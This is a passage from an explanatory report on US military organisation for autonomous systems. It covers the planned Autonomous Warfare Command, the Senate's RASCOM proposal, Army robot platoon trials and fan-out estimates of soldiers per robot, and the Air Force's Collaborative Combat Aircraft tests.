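On the narrower question of learning, Ukrainian experience favours the lawmakers. The robot unit NC13, which carries out only strike missions, succeeded with machines that most units had given up on, and Ukraine is keeping its specialist brigades alongside the drone companies in its infantry battalions. The Army could rightly reply that a school or test centre can do the learning without taking 600 infantrymen from a combat brigade, but a school doesn't have to use what it teaches in combat. Less than a year was also very little time to find out whether the battalion worked.

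### Commands that equip and commands that fight

Since the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, the US military services, such as the Army, Navy and Air Force, have supplied trained troops and equipment, and the heads of the combatant commands have directed those troops in operations, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can the Latest Plan for CYBERCOM Stave Off Calls* explains. Some of the 11 combatant commands cover a region, such as Europe or the Indo-Pacific, and others cover a function, such as transport.

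The Army recruits a drone company's soldiers, chooses their drones, writes their manuals and decides on their promotions. Soldiers call this work "force generation". Using the company in operations is called "employment", and if it goes from Texas to Poland, its orders to fly come down from the general who heads European Command. The Army's chief of staff, the service's most senior officer, has no say in whether the company attacks a particular target.

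The split affects who is accountable for a machine's actions. If a drone attacks the wrong vehicle, the commander who employed it has to explain the order, and the organisation that generated the force has to explain the training, the testing and the number of drones it expected each operator to handle.

Two existing commands depart from the usual division between commands that direct operations and services that supply forces. Special Operations Command, which Congress created in 1986, directs operations and also buys some of its own equipment with its own budget. Cyber Command is closer to the usual pattern and has had trouble with it. Joshua Stiefel, a former congressional staff member who co-chairs a commission on the subject, told the magazine that its problems lie in force generation. Another critic in the same article said the cause was that no service makes cyber operations its first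 priority. Drones could easily be neglected in the same way, because air force leaders have usually flown fighters or bombers and navy leaders have usually commanded ships.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

In April 2026 Hegseth told a House committee that a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare was coming soon, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026). A sub-unified command sits under an existing combatant command. By 30 September the plan had become a full combatant command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in use. It would be the twelfth combatant command and the first new one since Space Command in 2019. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) describes its purpose as building and providing autonomous and robotic capabilities for the whole military.

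Hegseth wants Autonomous Warfare Command to have "service-like authorities". According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*, this would in practice mean some control over people, money and purchasing, as well as over forces in operations. He argued that civilian leaders can supply urgency, but that lasting change must be anchored in military command structures. The 173rd's battalion illustrates his point, since it lasted only about as long as the officials who had backed it stayed in their posts, though Hegseth himself had removed one of them.

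A team called Project Agincourt is designing the planned command. Hegseth named the project after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army in heavy armour. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. The project's chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, an enlisted Navy SEAL who previously led the development of uncrewed systems for a special operations unit. Both report directly to Hegseth.

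West and Strasiser set out their timetable in a one-page memo on 30 November. Vincent (2026) obtained the memo and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. By 4 December they were to send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on robotics career fields. By 31 December they are to consult Congress on the purchasing and service-like powers, and by 7 January the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander. The command should reach initial operational capability, the point at which it can do at least part of its job, by 1 October 2027.

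The memo also gives the mission the Pentagon has approved. Most of it concerns working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed systems, which is a service's job. But it ends with delivering "persistent combat power", which could mean either supplying other commanders or fighting. Nearly everything Hegseth's team has asked for so far (purchasing powers, career fields, a say over standards) belongs to force generation. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component of the command. So the command would mainly equip and train forces, although it has the title and rank of a command that fights. In the previous section's terms, it would be closer to General Lyamin's headquarters in Moscow than to Major Brovdi's grouping in Ukraine.

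### The Senate's rival proposal

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a command for robotic warfare three months before Hegseth did, partly inspired by Ukraine's drone service, according to Novelly (2026) in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. The committee's proposal is much easier to assess because it exists as legal text. Section 917 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the draft of the annual defence policy act, would allow but not require the president to set up a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, or RASCOM.

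RASCOM's commander would be responsible for generating forces, joint training, doctrine and common standards, but would use machines only "through other combatant commands". The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, wrote in *Wicker Helping Military Embrace 21st Century Warfare* (2026) that RASCOM is not meant to be "a standalone fighting force". RASCOM's commander could not control forces in another command's region unless that region's commander handed over control or the defence secretary ordered it. RASCOM would pay for a smaller headquarters in each region, under the regional commander's operational control.

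These rules would settle in advance the kind of dispute that Ukraine's two chains of command can cause. If the robotics headquarters in Europe wanted to send its drones against distant supply lines and the general commanding in Europe wanted them over the front, the general would decide. The two could still argue over matters that RASCOM controls, such as which drones to buy and how to train their operators.

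RASCOM could buy limited quantities for experiments, prototypes and first issue to units, with each contract capped at $20 million. For comparison, the Pentagon's current Drone Dominance Program costs $1.1 billion. The cap would not apply to machines that a service had already listed in a catalogue at an agreed price, so RASCOM could buy proven drones in quantity but could not start a big programme itself.

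RASCOM's authority over testing would be larger and more questionable. Its commander would be the principal authority for operational tests of robotic systems and would judge whether they were effective and suitable, while a subordinate headquarters would write their requirements. Combining these roles should speed up the process, but it also means that a commander who has asked for a drone and bought the first batch would then decide whether it works. The Pentagon's independent test director would keep oversight of the programmes already on that office's list, but many cheap drones may never be on it.

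Section 917 does not set how many machines one person may direct or what the machines may decide. Under the closest provision, RASCOM would set standards for "human systems integration", the fit between operators and equipment. The more important decisions on both questions would therefore come later, in the command's own manuals and tests.

Senate staff expect this centralisation to be temporary. One told reporters that the command would help the military "integrate and go fast" and later hand force generation for uncrewed systems to the services, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). The staff blamed earlier failures on having no one to do this work. Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy autonomous systems quickly, had bought machines without a coherent way to turn them into trained units for the combatant commands,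 and the Pentagon dissolved it in 2025. The Army similarly concentrated first and dispersed later with the 173rd's battalion, but it dispersed after less than a year.

### Objections, law and money

The Air & Space Forces Association's *AFA Opposes Proposed Robotic and Autonomous Command* (2026) gives the main objection, that a command should not be built around one type of weapon. An uncrewed aircraft has more in common with a crewed aircraft than with a robot boat, so the people who develop the two kinds of aircraft should work together. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general at the association's research institute, added that machines under a separate command "risk being separated from the commanders responsible for the outcome of the fight."

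The association lobbies for the Air Force, which stands to lose influence if the command goes ahead, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Deptula's point is weaker against the Senate's text than against a Ukrainian-style branch, because regional commanders would keep control of the machines in their area. The point about development is harder to answer, because a RASCOM that trains drone crews apart from pilots could produce aircraft and tactics that fit badly with the crewed force, and rules about operational control would not fix that afterwards.

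Others object to adding a headquarters at all. In December 2025 the Pentagon was considering cutting the number of combatant commands from 11 to 8. Experts who spoke to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft expect a new command to bring redundancy and waste and to hold back the technology it is meant to spread.

Congress may make the argument moot. Vincent reports that a new unified combatant command needs authorisation in law. In late November the House and Senate were still negotiating the final defence policy act, and the chair of the House Armed Services Committee signalled difficulties for the new command, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If Congress does not authorise the command, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" under the memo. Hegseth could then assign staff,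 tasks and powers he already holds to a new headquarters, but not powers or money that Congress has never granted him. A command built by delegation might therefore look much like the April plan.

Funding for the command is also uncertain. The Pentagon had counted on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate with a simple majority, to pay for starting it (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*). On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that a large defence bill of this kind was probably no longer viable, and said the administration would look for "different vehicles" (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*). Ten months before the target date, the command has an approved mission and a planning team, but it still lacks a law and secure funding.

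### The Army's own command and its test units

On 1 October, the day after Hegseth's speech, the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command without waiting for Congress. He also put a single office in charge of buying the Army's priority autonomous systems, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). The Army can create the command on its own authority because the command only equips and develops forces, which is a service's role.

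The new command is mostly the existing Futures and Concepts Command, which LaNeve renamed and which already oversaw the Army's combat research laboratories, medical research and joint experiments, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Three-star will head Army’s new autonomy command*. A three-star general will lead it. The Army also made Fort Rucker, its helicopter training base in Alabama, a centre of excellence for drone autonomy.

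What is new is a set of test units for each corps. They include:

- a fires battery, an artillery unit with autonomous launchers or guns
- a watercraft company, whose boats could carry supplies between islands or along a coast
- an armoured reconnaissance company, which would go ahead of the main force to find the enemy
- a breaching company, which would open lanes through minefields and other obstacles
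- aerial reconnaissance and lift companies, some of which would pair crewed helicopters with uncrewed aircraft so that the crews can find targets beyond their own view

Breaching is probably the best candidate for machines, because engineers have to work slowly in a place the enemy has chosen and is usually watching, and a robot destroyed there spares a crew. The other units mostly take over long, distant or repetitive jobs.

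The Army has thus closed a specialised unit in one place and planned several in another, on the word of the same acting chief of staff. The two decisions are compatible because small drones are cheap enough to issue to every platoon, while an uncrewed boat or breaching vehicle is expensive and needs its own mechanics. A battalion might use such a machine twice in a campaign, so it makes sense for a corps to own a few and lend them out. LaNeve said that the command's work "goes beyond drones".

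A unit that borrows the machines has to learn to use them in a hurry. A breaching company held by a corps will often meet the infantry it supports only a day or two before an attack. Unless the corps sends the company to exercises all year, the infantry will have to trust that the lane is clear without having trained with the robots that cleared it.

The Army is also training specialists to work with the machines. Its first Robotics Technician Integrators graduated in October 2026, and some will join the test units. They are warrant officers (specialty code 390A), technical experts who rank above sergeants and below lieutenants and can spend a whole career on one subject. Hegseth has said that every service will phase in specialties for autonomy, and the Senate bill would require each service's part of RASCOM to have its own training courses and promotion tracks.

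Without a specialty code for drones, an infantry sergeant who has spent a year flying them is still classed as an infantryman, and the sergeant's next post and promotion will depend on infantry work. Wicker makes the same complaint about the Navy's Task Force 59, which used an uncrewed boat to pick up two Army helicopter crewmen from the Strait of Hormuz in June. He wants service in such units to stop being a temporary assignment. The 173rd's soldiers are returning to the infantry with the skills they learned, and a specialty would at least have let the Army find them again. The new technicians are meant to spread autonomous systems through the force, which was also the Army's aim in closing the specialised battalion.

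### The comparison with 1928

Planners have compared the present effort with the mechanised force that the US Army tried in 1928. The secretary of war, Dwight Davis, had watched a British experimental force of tanks and motor vehicles on exercise and ordered an American equivalent. That summer the Army assembled tanks, armoured cars, motorised infantry and artillery at Camp Meade in Maryland. Most of the tanks dated from the First World War and kept breaking down, and the force dispersed after about three months. A second attempt began in Virginia in 1930, but the next year a new chief of staff, Douglas MacArthur, dissolved that force too and told each branch to mechanise itself. The infantry went on using tanks to support riflemen, and the cavalry used them for the jobs it had done on horseback. The Army had no armoured division until July 1940, after German tanks had overrun France.

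MacArthur's instruction closely resembles the Army's reason for closing the 173rd's battalion. If every branch adopts a new machine for itself, each tends to fit it to its existing work, and nobody is responsible for finding out what the machine makes possible. On this reading, the lawmakers were right to worry.

The comparison has weak points, though. The tanks of 1928 were worn out, and the Depression soon left no money for better ones, so even a well-protected force might have achieved little. There was also no war at the time to prove the sceptics wrong. Battalion commanders today can see in Ukraine the consequences of neglecting drones, and those who fought Iran have seen them at first hand.

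The expertise also survived dispersal in 1931, because some soldiers kept working with the machines full time while everyone else adopted them slowly. The cavalry kept a small mechanised unit at Fort Knox in Kentucky, which grew into a brigade, and in 1940 the Army built its Armored Force largely from that brigade and the infantry's tank units. The corps test units could preserve expertise in the same way now, if they last longer than the 173rd's battalion did.

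The precedent offers less support for having Autonomous Warfare Command fight. The Armored Force at Fort Knox organised and trained the armoured divisions of 1940, which mixed tanks with infantry, artillery and engineers. Overseas, they fought under the same corps and army commanders as other divisions. The Senate bill prescribes roughly the same arrangement for robots.

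## US Army robot platoons: how many soldiers each robot needs

Since 2020, the US Army has been testing robots in units much smaller than the new corps test units. In most of the experiments with published numbers, the soldiers running the robots outnumbered the machines. The Army wants one soldier to run several robots, and the fan-out formula introduced earlier gives a rough estimate of how many one soldier can manage.

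### The platoon at Fort Moore

The Army's first robot platoon trained at Fort Moore (now Fort Benning), Georgia. It had 18 soldiers, all infantrymen. Young and Winstead describe that number as the minimum thought workable. Four of the soldiers formed the headquarters: the platoon leader, the platoon sergeant, a radio operator and a driver.

Another five soldiers made up the air section. One team flew a reconnaissance drone to find targets, and a second team attacked them with loitering munitions and an armed drone that could drop four small bombs. The ground section had nine soldiers under a staff sergeant. Its main machines were three ORIGINs, small load-carrying vehicles that the Army had converted, usually to carry a machine gun. Each ORIGIN needed two soldiers, one to operate the vehicle and one to fire the gun. Two more soldiers each steered a four-legged robot to look inside buildings,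 and flew small drones when they weren't using the robots.

The Army's slogan for this is "no blood for first contact". Aerial drones go first, armed ground robots follow, and soldiers come last. General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, described one practice attack on a building in a talk reported by Military Times. Robots laid a smoke screen so that 20 soldiers with four robotic vehicles could cross open ground. Other robots jammed the enemy's signals, and drones dropped small camera robots on the roofs. Smaller drones flew in through the windows and sent back a plan of the interior, and then robot dogs went in.

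The air section did best. In exercises it "destroyed" whole platoons and armoured vehicles before any soldier fired. The ground robots drew fire away from the soldiers, but they were fragile, ran short of power and could not go far from their operators. Drones that relayed the radio signal extended the robots' range, so Young and Winstead would like the platoon to have a dedicated relay aircraft. Young commanded the company, so these judgements come from people close to the experiment. Young and Winstead give no figures for how an ordinary infantry platoon would have done against the same opponent.

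Soldiers steered the robots and fired their weapons, as with NC13's armed robots in Ukraine, though some of the drones could fly between preset points. The staff sergeant directed the guns as a weapons squad leader would, telling the gunners how fast to fire and keeping the enemy under continuous fire, so the sergeant would share responsibility for a bad shot with the gunner. Arrangements for the armed drones were less settled because the Army was still working out its policy for using them at such a low level.

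### The Robotic Combat Vehicle experiments

The Army wanted a larger robot, the Robotic Combat Vehicle, for its armoured units. It was to scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks, while its operators rode behind in a control vehicle. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes a 2019 plan for three sizes. The lightest, at up to 10 tons, was expendable, and the heaviest, at up to 30 tons, was supposed to survive as well as a crewed vehicle.

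Soldiers first tested robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, for about a month in summer 2020. From two control vehicles adapted from the Bradley fighting vehicle, they operated four stand-in robots built on the chassis of an old troop carrier. According to Roque's *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*, the general in charge was "blown away" by a map that showed soldiers where the robots were. The software for spotting targets worked only when the vehicle stood still, and the weapon mounts needed more work to stay steady on rough ground. The Army then asked industry for ways to reduce operators' mental load, according to Defense Daily's *Army Details Lessons Learned To Date On Robotic Combat Vehicle Effort*. A second experiment with more robots followed in Texas in August 2022, according to Mobility Engineering's *AUSA 2023* (2023).

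By 2024 the Army had settled on one control vehicle for every two robots. The vehicle would carry five soldiers: a driver, and two pairs who each ran one robot. In July a cavalry platoon from Fort Cavazos, Texas, tested this ratio with two control vehicles and four robots, and found that it needed a third control vehicle. It used three for the same four robots at the National Training Center in California that September, according to Lacdan (2024), in *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*. If each vehicle carried five soldiers, the platoon went from 10 soldiers to 15 without gaining a robot, as Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* worked out. (A subheading in that article gives three control vehicles for every two robots, but its own text and the Army's account both have four robots.)

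Brigadier General Chad Chalfont, who headed the Army's armour school, said the platoon needed the third vehicle to operate effectively and to use different radio networks. The soldiers also had to learn to talk among themselves while reporting to their company commander. So at least part of the extra crew's work seems to have been communication, which better driving software would not have removed.

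Colonel Scott Shaw, who worked on the Army's future infantry and armour, told Lacdan that the Army still needed two soldiers for one robot in some cases, but was working towards one soldier for many robots.

### What remains of the plan for 2027

In March 2025 the Army said it would field its first "human-machine integrated formation" platoons in 2027, one type for armoured units and one for infantry, according to Breaking Defense's *Army eyeing first Human Machine Integrated Formations in 2027*. The Washington Times (2025) reported the same date. The Army planned to develop them in three overlapping stages:

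- Up to fiscal 2027, robots would mainly scout and help to hide the unit, with many soldiers steering them from fairly close by.
- From fiscal 2027 to 2029, more autonomy would allow fewer operators, who could stay further back, and the robots could also fire on the enemy to keep it pinned down.
- From fiscal 2028 to 2030, robots would join attacks and carry supplies by themselves.

The first platoons would thus have arrived with the worst ratio of soldiers to robots, and any saving in people would have come later.

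By May 2025 the Army had decided to stop developing the Robotic Combat Vehicle, although companies had learned in early March that Textron had won the competition to build it. An Army source told Breaking Defense, in *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*, that the service did not want to rely on one vendor and pay almost $3 million for each vehicle. Brigadier General Anthony Gibbs, who now runs the Army's office for buying autonomous systems, has also cited small attack drones, which make an expensive ground robot hard to protect. The Army has turned to cheap machines that it can afford to lose in large numbers, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*.

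The Congressional Research Service thought at the time that the Army was looking for a cheaper route rather than cancelling the programme. However, two senior defence officials confirmed the cancellation to Defense Daily, in *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts*. In late 2026 Shephard Media's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options* still listed the vehicle as cancelled.

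The Army continued its work on robot platoons after the vehicle programme ended, at least for a while. In August 2025 Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, whose office ran the effort, said that a company would put commercial autonomy software into two platoons' worth of robots that the Army already owned. Soldiers would then use them at the National Training Center between October and December 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025). The Army chose AeroVironment, an American drone maker, to supply the planning and control software, according to Defense Daily's *AV Tapped As Lead Software Integrator For Army's Human-Machine Integrated Formation Effort*.

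Since then the Army has reorganised the work. Gibbs's office opened in February 2026. In its briefing, the U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), the office promises autonomy for whole formations but does not name the platoons. The briefing lists Lieutenant Colonel Jonathan Judy, who had presented the 2027 plan, as head of a team for supply and protection. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) reports that in October the Army ordered that priority autonomous systems reach units by fiscal 2028, and that General LaNeve named long-range fires, protection, tanks, logistics and breaching as the new command's subjects. Some platoons may still appear in 2027, but the Army's attention has moved to other units.

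### Fan-out

Rasch has given the clearest statement of the Army's goal, which is for one operator to control four robots and whatever they carry. Whether that is realistic depends on how much attention each robot needs.

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah, proposed fan-out in the early 2000s as a measure of how many robots one person can control at once. It is calculated from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can be left alone before it does its job too badly to be useful. Interaction time is how long an operator then needs to set it right.

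fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a robot can patrol by itself for four minutes and then needs one minute of instructions, the fan-out is 4 ÷ 1 + 1, or five robots. The operator instructs robot A in the first minute, B in the second, and so on through E in the fifth. By the end of that minute, A has been alone for four minutes and needs instructions again. The operator is always busy, so a sixth robot would have to stand idle.

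Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later added waiting time. A robot may have to wait while the operator deals with another one, or while the operator works out where this robot is and what it was doing.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example also waits one minute while the operator looks at the map and the camera picture before giving instructions, the fan-out falls from five to three, since 4 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1 = 3. Each robot now takes two minutes of the operator's time, so after A, B and C six minutes have passed and A has again been alone for four.

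A robot that someone steers all the time has a neglect time of almost zero, so its fan-out is about one. Driving over rough ground and searching for targets have to happen at the same time, so the Army assigned two operators to each robot, which put its fan-out below one. The formula cannot produce a value that low because it assumes that one person can do everything the robot needs.

Rasch's goal requires a neglect time three times as long as the interaction and waiting time combined. If an operator needs 30 seconds to understand a robot's situation and another 30 to instruct it, the robot has to operate without help for three minutes. This looked far off in 2024. After a test of off-road driving software that June, an official quoted by the Congressional Research Service said industry was "nowhere near where people think".

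Driving has improved since. In October 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency for high-risk technology, tested four ground robots at Fort Knox. An operator received a tip about a simulated enemy and sent the robots to find it. One scouted ahead while the other three waited, then two of them moved up, and the last looked over the area after a simulated rocket strike. A technical adviser said that movement and detection were autonomous, and that the robots drove off-road at least as fast as a human driver. They could not fire until a person approved it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. This is the four-to-one ratio Rasch asked for, but developers ran the demonstration. Soldiers are due to join further tests in December.

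The other way to raise fan-out is to shorten the interaction. In 2025 Rasch said that every robot still had its own controller, and operators lose time each time they switch devices. A common controller would help, so the Army made it part of the platoons' first stage. Operators can also give one order to several robots, as DARPA has tried with swarms, or give an uncrewed aircraft a goal and let it work out the route. In the first case, the fan-out formula gives the number of groups an operator can control, and in the second, it includes a longer period of independent work.

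### What the formula leaves out

Fan-out treats robots as if they needed help at evenly spaced times. That may be roughly true of robots patrolling separate warehouses, but a platoon's robots are on the same road and facing the same enemy. If an ambush hits all five robots in the earlier example at once, and each needs a minute of the operator's help, the fifth waits four minutes, while an attack drone may need only a few seconds to reach it.

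An army can respond by giving each operator fewer robots than the formula allows or by accepting that some will be lost. Losses are easier to accept when robots are cheap, which is one reason the Army's move away from the $3 million vehicle may improve its ratio of soldiers to robots more than any improvement in software.

Combat also changes the two times in the formula. A robot on a quiet road may need a glance every ten minutes. Once it finds the enemy, a person has to look at each target and decide whether to fire, so interaction time rises and neglect time falls sharply. A single fan-out figure for a robot therefore means little. Planning depends on the fan-out during a fight, which will usually be the lowest.

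The formula also leaves out radio problems. It assumes that instructions arrive when the operator sends them, but links fail, and units with many robots have to keep their own radios and drones from jamming one another. Rasch wanted the platoons to have backup networks because, he said, "We don't want a robot wandering off the battlefield." When a link drops, someone has to find another route for the signal or send a relay drone, and that person isn't controlling robots in the meantime.

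A robot platoon also needs soldiers who do not operate the robots. Someone has to drive the control vehicle, and others have to guard the operators, who cannot watch their surroundings while looking at screens. Soldiers are also needed to charge and change batteries, make repairs and bring up spare parts. During the early training at Fort Moore, the manufacturers' representatives did some of this work, and Rasch later said he wanted equipment tough enough to work without "a whole bunch of contractors". Ukraine's NC13 keeps its own workshop, and the planned Russian drone regiments have about 15 people for each crew.

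### The laboratory simulation

The Army Research Laboratory's study of 30 September 2026 tested whether a mixed formation would overload its soldiers. Its 13 soldiers ran one crewed control vehicle, two Robotic Combat Vehicles, an aircraft of the kind meant to replace today's helicopters, and a shared supply of small drones launched from larger platforms. They fought an opposing force that other people controlled. The vehicles existed only in the simulation, since the Army had stopped developing the real ones the year before.

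The soldiers' ratings of their own workload stayed stable as the missions became more complicated, according to Military Times. That is encouraging, because an overloaded operator cannot take on another robot. But the ratings were subjective, and the soldiers' growing practice may have offset the added difficulty. The missions were also simulated, so the soldiers did not face mud, flat batteries or fear.

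The result is weaker evidence on manpower. Thirteen soldiers is a lot for two ground robots, even though they also ran an aircraft and drones. The published findings concern the formation as a whole, so they support the view that such a team can cope but do not show how many machines each soldier could have handled. Another study by the laboratory, on autonomous scouting, listed communications, trust and mental load among the subjects that still need research.

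### Do robots save manpower?

The table compares the setups with known numbers. The Fort Moore count includes the platoon's three ORIGINs, two robot dogs, reconnaissance drone and armed drone, but not the loitering munitions or the small drones that the dogs' operators flew at other times.

| Setup | People | Robots | People per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Moore platoon, 2024 | 18 | 7 | 2.6 |
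| Cavalry platoon, July 2024 | about 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Same platoon, September 2024 | about 15 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Rainey's idea for a tank company | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| DARPA test, October 2026 | 1 operator | 4 | 0.25 |

The last row counts only the operator, not the technicians who also attended the test. The other rows also leave out some people, such as battalion mechanics.

In Rainey's example, a company of 14 tanks receives four robots, ten soldiers and a couple of armoured carriers. An American tank has a crew of four, so the ten soldiers add nearly a fifth to the 56 who crew the tanks. That is 2.5 soldiers per robot, fewer than a tank needs. At the cavalry platoon's ratio of 3.8, the difference almost disappears, and the robot is a much lighter vehicle than a tank. At either ratio, the company gets bigger unless the Army removes some tanks.

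Better autonomy would reduce the number of soldiers needed, but by less than the fan-out figure suggests. In the Fort Moore platoon, eight soldiers ran the five ground robots. If better software let one soldier run all five, an eightfold improvement, the ground section would shrink from nine people to two, the operator and the section leader. The headquarters and the air section would stay the same, so the platoon would go from 18 soldiers to 11, a cut of about 40%. Adding a mechanic or a crew for the relay drone would make the cut smaller.

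The Army wants robots so that a machine gets hit before a soldier does. "It's really about risk," Rainey said. The Army does not really claim that robots reduce the number of soldiers it needs. One of its leaders' messages about the programme is that machines will not replace humans, and Rainey said that trying to replace them would take a long time.

Still, an army that suffers fewer casualties eventually needs fewer recruits. A hypothetical scouting unit of ten soldiers on foot that loses two people a month needs 24 replacements in a year, so 34 people pass through it. A unit of 15 soldiers running robots that loses one person every two months needs six replacements, so 21 people pass through it. The robot unit is 50% larger on any given day but needs far fewer people over the year. This is the best argument that robots save manpower, and it fits Ukraine's situation better than that of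 an army at peace.

The saving depends on keeping the operators alive, however. The early American platoons would have had to put more operators close to their robots, and the third control vehicle in 2024 meant another five soldiers near the front. If the enemy learns to hunt the control vehicles, the robot unit's losses rise and the saving shrinks. Operators who are hard to train would also take longer to replace than riflemen, though Young and Winstead report that infantrymen mastered all of the platoon's robots in about two weeks.

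In a more direct test set up by the Army Reserve at Camp Grayling, Michigan, soldiers from two combat engineer companies compared an ordinary breach of an obstacle with one that used ground robots and drones, recording time, fuel, manpower and effectiveness. *From manned breach to robotic maneuver* (Mashack, An and Walz, 2026) describes the method but gives no results. A fair count of manpower would have to include the mechanics and drivers the robots need and, for the ordinary breach, replacements for soldiers hurt while clearing the obstacle by hand.

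## Uncrewed combat aircraft led by a pilot

The US Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct uncrewed jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), while flying their own aircraft. In the US Army's trials, by contrast, soldiers steered robots from a vehicle that somebody else was driving. The CCA would fly ahead of or beside crewed fighters, carry extra missiles and sensors, and take risks that commanders would not ask a pilot to take.

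### What has flown

Two designs are in production, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. The test aircraft are designated YFQ-42 and YFQ-44. The Air Force buys the software separately from the airframe. "Flight autonomy" keeps the aircraft stable and safe, and "mission autonomy" does the tactical work that a pilot would otherwise do. Shortly before a February panel, a test aircraft switched from one company's mission software to another's in mid-flight, according to the panel's transcript, AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026).

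The tests became more demanding during 2026. In February an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone standing in for a CCA. In July a Fury fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a virtual target over the Mojave Desert, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. In October an F-22 pilot directed a Fury, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. In November Shield AI's software flew several CCAs in formation for the first time and practised attacks from beyond visual range, as Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

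By 3 December two of each type had flown about 1,785 miles from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) presumes that crewed aircraft escorted them, because civil aviation rules restrict where drones may fly. The Air Force wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032. The two cockpit tests each involved a single drone, so they do not show how well a pilot can lead several.

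### Who owns the aircraft

The Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada is working out how to use uncrewed combat aircraft led by a pilot. It started in 2023 as a detachment of the 53rd Wing and became its own squadron in June 2025, according to Task & Purpose's *Air Force sets up new Experimental Operations Unit for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2025). The unit answers to Air Combat Command, which trains and equips the Air Force's fighter units. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, has a background in remotely operated drones, and he built up the unit with an F-35 pilot.

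Jensen's unit works beside the manufacturers' test teams, whereas operational crews usually receive an aircraft only after engineers have finished most of the testing. During an exercise at Creech in July, its airmen refuelled Furies, loaded them with inert missiles and launched them again, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The Air Force's operational test centre watched, and its commander said such exercises could supply data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process" (MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*).

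Creech is a test site for now. General Atomics delivered a Vengeance there in September, but Anduril had not yet announced where it would base the Fury (Stassis, 2026, *General Atomics delivers FQ-42 Vengeance to Nevada air base*). In May 2025, the Air Force named Beale Air Force Base in California as its preferred location for an operational "Aircraft Readiness Unit", which would keep CCAs ready to deploy anywhere in the world. The unit would fly few daily sorties because the aircraft are semi-autonomous (U.S. Air Force, *DAF begins ground testing for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, selects Beale AFB*). A spokesperson said it would need about a tenth as many people as a traditional squadron of remotely piloted aircraft (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New CCA Unit at Beale Won’t Be ‘Schoolhouse’ to Teach Pilots*).

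This ratio and the far worse one that the Army's robot platoons achieved measure different things. Much of the Air Force's saving comes from leaving the aircraft on the ground in peacetime, and its count excludes the fighter pilots who would lead them.

Jensen said that the Air Force calls the future units "autonomous fighter squadrons" and had not decided whether they need a new specialty. The drones would have squadrons of their own and be lent to a pilot from another squadron for a few hours. This makes it harder for pilots to build trust in a CCA, which the officers on the February panel agreed comes from seeing it do the same thing correctly many times. The Beale unit will not train pilots to manage the drones, and if its aircraft rarely fly, most of that repetition will have to happen in simulators or during a few exercises.

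### One sortie

The rules for commanding these aircraft are still in draft. According to *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), Air Combat Command has written three volumes of flying manuals for them. Major Greg Search was the first Air Force pilot to operate a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). A hypothetical sortie, based on officers' statements and ordinary Air Force practice, shows how authority would probably move.

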